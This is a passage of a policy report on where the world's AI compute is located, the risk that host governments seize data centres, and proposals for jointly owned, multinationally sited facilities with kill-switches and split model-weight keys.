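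The insurance rates could be too low. By one estimate the researchers cite, war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a $44 billion site for its full value would cost $2.2 billion a year, about a quarter of the annual cost of running it. But some measures of financial risk in the region have stabilised since the fighting began, and owners may not insure the full value.

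Companies and investors responded cautiously. Amazon pointed to its cloud chief's "excitement about investing long term" in the region, while Google and Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Next Web. The World Economic Forum expects a lasting slowdown because lenders will remember the attacks even if the war ends quickly. The Middle East Institute disagrees, arguing that the strikes did not deter investors and that the region's basic advantages remain. The Saudi company Humain still aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long conflict would have little effect on data centre construction worldwide unless it escalated dramatically.

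Even if the last two judgements are right, balanced siting could still suffer. If companies cancelled Gulf projects and sent the chips to Texas, the world total would hardly change, but the American share would rise. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5 of the almost 24 gigawatts in Europe 2031's list of large projects outside Europe, the United States and China. They are also among the few large hosts that might stay neutral in a crisis between the United States and China.

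### China's spare power and scarce chips

China is short of chips rather than power. It generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, and its officials can override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make.

Chinese chips need much more electricity for the same compute. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,200 at Nusajaya. The world average is closer to 870, assuming the 30 gigawatts run about 20 million H100e. The January 2026 baseline's figure of 1,500 per megawatt seems to count only the chips' own power, so it exaggerates Horinger's disadvantage. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e on 351 megawatts in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt,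 so the campus will probably become less efficient as it grows.

To match an American-led bloc that included every other country, China would need new capacity equal to 80% of the world's present stock, or about 16 million H100e. This would take about 13 gigawatts of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Nusajaya, or about 34 gigawatts with Huawei chips like those at Horinger. The additional power, roughly 20 gigawatts, would use about 145 terawatt-hours a year, only 1.5% of China's electricity generation.

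The larger penalty is cost. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. A new American site would cost about $37,000 per H100e, assuming $44 billion per gigawatt and Nusajaya's efficiency. At those prices, 16 million H100e would cost $1.3 trillion with Huawei's chips and $0.6 trillion with Nvidia's.

However, the supply of chips, rather than electricity or money, limits how fast China can build. All the chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. If foreign designers supplied chips, China could probably house them sooner than most other countries, though the Carnegie model does not include China. Under any plan that limits the whole American-led bloc and not just the United States, China would therefore face the fewest physical obstacles to hosting data centres, but also the most political obstacles.

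### Announced projects and forecasts to 2031

Europe 2031 lists large projects outside Europe and forecasts 21 gigawatts within it. Together these come to almost 45 gigawatts. If American building had stopped at the start of 2026, 13 gigawatts of new capacity elsewhere would have cut the US share to one half, and 35 gigawatts would have cut it to one third. However, Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* (2026) expects less than half of the 262 gigawatts of data-centre capacity announced for all uses to be built. If the same were true of the 45 gigawatts, the capacity built would still cover the 13 gigawatts but not the 35.

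The United States is still building data centres. The Stargate sites there, which serve OpenAI, should alone exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, as much as the whole Gulf planned. Only 0.3 gigawatts of that was running in April 2026, but six more sites were under construction.

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts for 2031, with just under 70%, or about 255 gigawatts, in the United States. China would have 55, Europe almost 21 and all other countries about 41. To cut the US share to one half, companies would have to build 70 of its 255 gigawatts elsewhere, which is more than the forecast for Europe and those other countries combined. To cut it to one third, they would have to build about 130 elsewhere.

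If China's chips stayed as far behind as Europe 2031 estimates they are today, its 15% of gigawatts in 2031 would provide about 7% of the world's compute, measured in H100e. The American share would be about three quarters, slightly more than the 72% it is now. China's share would be higher if it obtained more Nvidia chips.

Xie and colleagues project a much smaller total for 2030, 48.5 gigawatts of AI capacity, but a similar American share of 73%, or 35.3 gigawatts. They project 2.5 gigawatts in China and 1.4 in the United Kingdom. The totals differ mainly because Xie and colleagues add up sites and expansion plans that companies and governments have disclosed, while Europe 2031 estimates how many chips factories can produce and assumes that companies will find somewhere to put them.

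Companies usually disclose plans only a few years ahead, so a count of disclosed sites is better read as a minimum. If world capacity grew 2.2-fold from 30 gigawatts, it would pass 48.5 gigawatts before the end of 2026. The study's figure for China is also lower than the country's probable current capacity of about 3.5 gigawatts, based on Europe 2031's estimate that China has 11.5% of the world total. Another Epoch AI estimate, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, is more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030.

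The two forecasts give similar American shares, but this is only weak evidence that either is right. Xie and colleagues probably overstate the American share because American companies disclose more. Europe 2031 calculates it as whatever remains after China, Europe and the rest. Still, both forecasts keep the American share well above half, and the capacity announced elsewhere is too small to bring it down to half.

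Electricity shortages in the United States could change this without any agreement. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 255 gigawatts of AI data centres would equal a fifth of it. By one estimate, the country added only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. Legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new data centres. If these limits held American sites to 185 gigawatts and companies built the other 70 abroad, the United States would have half the world's capacity in 2031.

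Companies can get around some of these limits. The International Energy Agency calculates that the American and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the sites cut their grid demand 1% of the time. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI sites by 2030.

Any capacity that moved abroad would probably go first to countries where American companies can build quickly and feel safe, such as Canada and Finland. That would leave less for the American government to seize at home, but would do little to narrow the gap between the American-led bloc and China.

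## Jointly owned facilities placed in several countries

Moving chips abroad or building new sites there leaves the chips with their present owners, most of them American companies. Governments could instead pool part of the world's compute, own it jointly and spread the sites over several countries. Joint ownership gives each partner a vote and a claim on computing time, but a host country could still seize the site on its territory, so jointly owned sites need to be balanced across countries as much as private ones do.

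### What a host would hold after a seizure

Suppose states pool a fraction p of all compute, and every country contributes in proportion to what it hosts. A host with a share s keeps (1 − p)s outside the pool. If a part q of the pool stands on its territory and it seizes everything within its borders, it ends up with

host's share = (1 − p)s + pq

Setting this equal to a limit t gives the size of the pool that would bring the host down to that limit:

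p = (s − t) ÷ (s − q)

The table applies this to the American share of 72% and the limits of one half and one third.

| Part of the pool in the United States | Pool needed to reach one half | Pool needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% of world compute | 54% |
| One tenth | 35% | 62% |
| One quarter | 47% | 82% |
| One half | 100% | Not possible |

Pooling moves the American share of the world's compute towards the fraction of the pool that the United States hosts, and cannot take it below that fraction. If the United States hosts half the pool, its share falls by only 2.2 percentage points for each tenth of the world's compute that states pool, and reaches 50% only when they pool all of it.

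The smallest pool in the table would have held 4.6 million H100e in January 2026. The United States would contribute 22% of the world's compute to it, and other countries 9%. Pooling does not reduce the amount of compute that has to leave the United States, because American companies would have to move the same 22% abroad without a pool. Its advantage is that a joint operator could train its own staff, making the sites more likely to keep running if Washington ordered American companies to withdraw.

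Governments could also fill the pool with new chips. For the American share to fall to one half within a year, American sites could receive only 36% of that year's chips. If they kept receiving 78% of the chips that did not go to the pool, the pool would have to take 54% of the year's output. In 2027 that would be about 33 million H100e, which would cost around $1.2 trillion and use about 28 gigawatts of IT power at the efficiency of the Nusajaya campus.

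China's share of the world's compute would depend on how much of the pool it hosted. If states pooled 31% of the world's compute, kept it all out of the United States and placed a third of it in China, China would host 17% of the total, and countries other than the United States and China would host 33%. If China contributed its part but hosted none of the pool, its share would fall from 10% to 7%.

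### Forethought's plan

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, describes a joint project in some detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

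The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join. China could buy a stake later, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

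The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would go to countries in good standing, those that do not train frontier models without permission. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be based on equity, but companies would get none, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

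Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project that would place half of its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. The American half would make the plan more attractive to the US government, and the United States generally has cheaper electricity than the other likely founders and could expand its supply more easily. The plan is meant to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, on terms the United States might accept. Other countries would influence only a small number of decisions, and the United States would run the project from day to day.

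The model for jointly owned facilities is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days of deadlock. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it wanted the political credit for sharing it, and the network needed ground stations in other countries.

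Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share votes. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of seizure. Its satellites were in orbit, outside any country's territory, and members owned their ground stations individually, so no government could have taken the shared equipment by sending soldiers to a building.

According to the pooling formula, Forethought's siting rule would leave well over half of the world's compute in the United States. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise do, but doesn't say how much compute the project would have in total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 5% to 7% of the world's working compute for research and training. A project three times that size would have 15% to 21% of the world's compute, and the United States would still host 67% to 69%. A project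 ten times that size would reduce the American share to between 57% and 61%.

China would gain little from the plan. All nine founders are close partners of the United States, and only founders would host the project's data centres, so all the pooled chips would be in an American-led bloc. The terms would also be slow to change, since Forethought's draft treaty sets the deadline for permanent arrangements at five years after AGI is developed, or 2045 if that comes sooner. If the temptation to seize the data centres is greatest just after AGI is developed, that renegotiation could come too late.

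Forethought presents all this as tentative. In *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note with fuller footnotes, the author reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea. This is partly because AI research may speed up less abruptly than the author once expected, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

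### Shut-off switches and divided models

Besides its choice of sites, the plan would give leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Forethought includes both measures to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI.

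Switches can reduce what a host gains from the chips already on its soil, which siting cannot do. Suppose the pool holds half of the world's compute, with 25% of the world total in the United States and 25% in other countries. Outside the pool, American sites have another 36% and sites in other countries 14%. The result of an American seizure then depends on who uses the switches.

| What happens to the pooled sites | American compute | Everyone else's | American share of what still works |
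|---|---|---|---|
| All keep running | 61 | 39 | 61% |
| Other members shut down the sites in the United States | 36 | 39 | 48% |
| Both sides shut down all the sites they can | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| The United States blocks the switches at home and shuts down the sites abroad | 61 | 14 | 81% |

If the switches worked only against the host that carried out the seizure, the United States could host half the pool and its share of compute would still fall to one half, provided that the pool held 47% of the world's compute. Reducing its share to one third would require a pool holding 70%. But if every founder could shut down every site alone, the American government could use the switches against its partners, leaving them worse off than with no pool. Requiring six of the nine founders to agree to a shutdown, as Forethought proposes for decrypting the model, would prevent this and still let the other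 eight act without the United States.

The switches would also have to work against a government that was trying to disable them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes a state that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A host that had openly seized a data centre would already have accepted the consequences, and could study the chips for as long as it needed.

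A lock that disables chips unless several parties keep renewing their licences would be harder to defeat by cutting a cable. Scher and colleagues also mention this option, but it applies only to new chips, and a host might still remove the lock.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept switches controlled by other countries. In its milder variant, each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This works only if other members' chips are in the United States. In the example above, suppose the United States owned 52% of the chips at every pooled site. After a seizure, the other members could destroy their chips in the United States, which would leave the United States with 56% of the working compute. If the United States then destroyed the chips it owned abroad, its share would rise to 65%.

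A separate protection is to split the key that decrypts the stored model among the countries. Forethought suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, in which a chosen number of pieces can rebuild the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. With nine pieces and a threshold of six, a host that seized one country's piece could not decrypt the model.

The protection is weaker once the model is in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so a government that seized a site during operation might be able to copy them from the chips' memory, unless the hardware prevented it. Even if it failed, it would still have the computing capacity to train another model.

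### Where other joint projects would put their chips

Most proposals for joint AI projects give more detail on governance than on location. Many are named after CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a "CERN for AI" could provide computing power for any large research project, train frontier models, or work only on safety or on public goods such as clean energy. The paper also cites two projects in which geopolitical rivals cooperate. The International Space Station brings together the American and Russian space agencies, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, has seven funding members, including the United States, China and Russia.

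CERN and ITER are useful precedents for sharing costs, but poor ones for spreading facilities across countries. CERN is based on a single site and had 22 member countries in 2021, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). ITER also has one site, in France. The partners can accept a single site because a government that seized a particle accelerator or an experimental reactor would gain little power over other countries.

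In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the most centralised proposal, a single highly secure facility in a neutral location. They give Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. No one else would be allowed to train advanced models. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which they expect would involve further trade-offs in security and control.

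If the whole pool is at a single site, q is one for the host. A host with almost no compute of its own would then hold a share of about p after seizing the pool, so a pool of more than half the world's compute would break even the looser limit. Singapore might struggle to use so many chips, but a stronger state could force it to hand them over. Dividing the pool equally among laboratories in nine countries would avoid this, since no host would gain more than a ninth of it.

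Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Every group of connected chips with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a facility that the national government had declared to an international body, but each country would keep its chips on its own territory. Large private data centres could stay where they are, so the treaty would leave the present distribution of computing capacity unchanged.

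The draft treaty would also make it somewhat easier for a government to seize the chips on its own soil. It asks each government to gather its chips in few enough places for inspectors to watch, and to register them within 120 days. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could consolidate the chips using its constitutional power to take private property with compensation. A government that later broke the treaty would have a complete list of the chips on its soil and officials already present at many of the sites.

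The draft relies on other restraints. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, gives inspectors continuous access and, as a last resort, lets parties take military action against a state that tries to build superintelligence. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and move its larger chip clusters out of the country or disable them, but a government planning a seizure would be unlikely to give that notice.

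Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they leave out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or they could place key facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if an owner withdrew. Using third countries would work only if they were strong enough to resist pressure from the owners and none held enough chips to become a threat itself.

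### EuroHPC as a working precedent

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the closest existing example of pooled compute. It buys and runs supercomputers with its participating states. It owns some machines outright and co-owns others with states or groups of companies. The largest are in Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain.

The 2021 regulation that renewed the European Union's EuroHPC lets countries outside the EU take part, but only an organisation in an EU member state can host a machine. Member states choose hosts by qualified majority. Only the EU and the states that contribute resources to buying and running machines vote on those matters, and each machine's time is likewise shared among contributors. The governing board allocates the EU's share to users in member states and associated countries. Companies can buy a limited amount of time. The EU can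 also ask for direct access in an emergency, or for purposes it considers essential to its security and defence.

The size of the EU's contribution was disputed when the regulation was drafted. According to Parltrack, a website that follows European legislation, the European Commission proposed to pay 35% of the purchase price of mid-range machines. Members of the European Parliament wanted up to 50%, plus up to half of the running costs. If computing time were allocated in proportion to funding, a 35% contribution would leave 65% of a machine's time to the host country and its partners.

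These rules settle who may use a machine, but they do not physically stop a host from taking it. A government that locked out the joint operator would control the whole machine, including the EU's share of computing time. But it would break EU law and risk its standing with countries it depends on for trade and money. Some hosts can expect to receive a machine legally, because the regulation allows EuroHPC to transfer ownership to the host organisation.

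So far, no host could gain much by breaking the rules. The Council of the EU (2025) puts the most advanced of Europe's planned AI supercomputing centres at up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for mid-range models. Even if each processor were as fast as Nvidia's B300, such a centre would have about 62,500 H100e. That is 0.4% of the world's compute in January 2026 and about a tenth of the Nusajaya campus's. EuroHPC shows that states can agree on votes, costs and computing time for shared machines, but not whether a host would keep to the rules if the machines offered a decisive lead.

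### National fleets outside the pool

The 1946 plan for atomic energy put every dangerous plant in the pool, so p, the pooled share of total capacity, equals one in the pooling formula. A host that seized the plants on its territory would control only its part of the pool. The consultants could therefore protect everyone by choosing the sites well.

Joint AI projects would mostly leave large national fleets in place. If states built a perfectly balanced pool with 10% of the world's compute and put none of it in the United States, the American government could still seize the private data centres at home and hold 65% of the world's compute. The balance within the pool would not protect the other members, because the pool could not offset a fleet more than six times its size.

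Several proposals address this by giving the joint project a monopoly on frontier training. Forethought would require permission for outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning them above about 10²⁴. Such a rule would keep national fleets from producing frontier models in normal times, so a government that seized a fleet would start behind the joint project. This might restore some of the warning time that the 1946 consultants counted on.

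The warning could be short, however, because the rule limits how owners use their chips but leaves the chips in place. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per unit of computing capacity, a site as large as Colossus 2 would need about 15 minutes, and could carry out 10²⁷ operations in ten days. Most of the delay would come from assembling researchers, data and methods, and the government might already have done this in secret.

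Brookings argues that governments should decide which AI assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions. The joint owners of a group of facilities could, for example, train models in some countries and serve customers from others. But a host country that seized the chips used to serve customers could train models on them instead.

Limits on the national fleets would be more effective. *Taking control* (2023) combines the MAGIC project with a global cap on compute for AI development, so that the joint project would not have to race against outsiders. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) also aims to make advanced hardware easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council limit annual global chip production to replacements and modest expansion. Limiting production would slow everyone down but preserve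 the present imbalance unless the treaty changed where new chips went.

A stricter rule would freeze national fleets and send every new chip to the pool. At the recent growth rate, the pool would hold 62% of the world's compute after one year. The siting of the pool would then matter a great deal:

| Part of the pool in the United States | American share after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One quarter | 43% |
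| One half | 58% |

Even with this freeze, the US share would stay above one half under Forethought's siting rule. If a quarter of the pool were in the United States, the country would meet the looser limit within a year.

The pool would need about 62 million H100e in 2027. At present prices, the data centres would cost roughly $2.3 trillion, more than twice what the world spent on all data centres in 2026. Forethought thinks it might be politically difficult to put even $1 trillion into a single project. Private investors could supply part of the money in return for equity, as Forethought suggests, but the companies that now own most of the world's AI chips would have to stop expanding their own fleets.

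A limit would also have to cover installed chips and every country that could host a large number of new ones. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues that if the United States alone banned new data centres, companies could still build dangerous systems elsewhere or in existing data centres, and the country would be weaker economically and militarily. A global limit would address the problem of companies building elsewhere or in existing data centres. Whether it would also avoid weakening the United States depends on what other countries give up, and a rule that cut the United States' share from 72% to one half would require it to give up far more than any other country.

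The United States has some reasons to share computing capacity. The Carnegie Endowment argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Forethought adds that allies could help pay for the project and secure its chip supply, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead without them. These are reasons to pool capacity with allies, but they don't give the United States a reason to place pooled sites in China, which would be necessary to narrow the gap between the two blocs.
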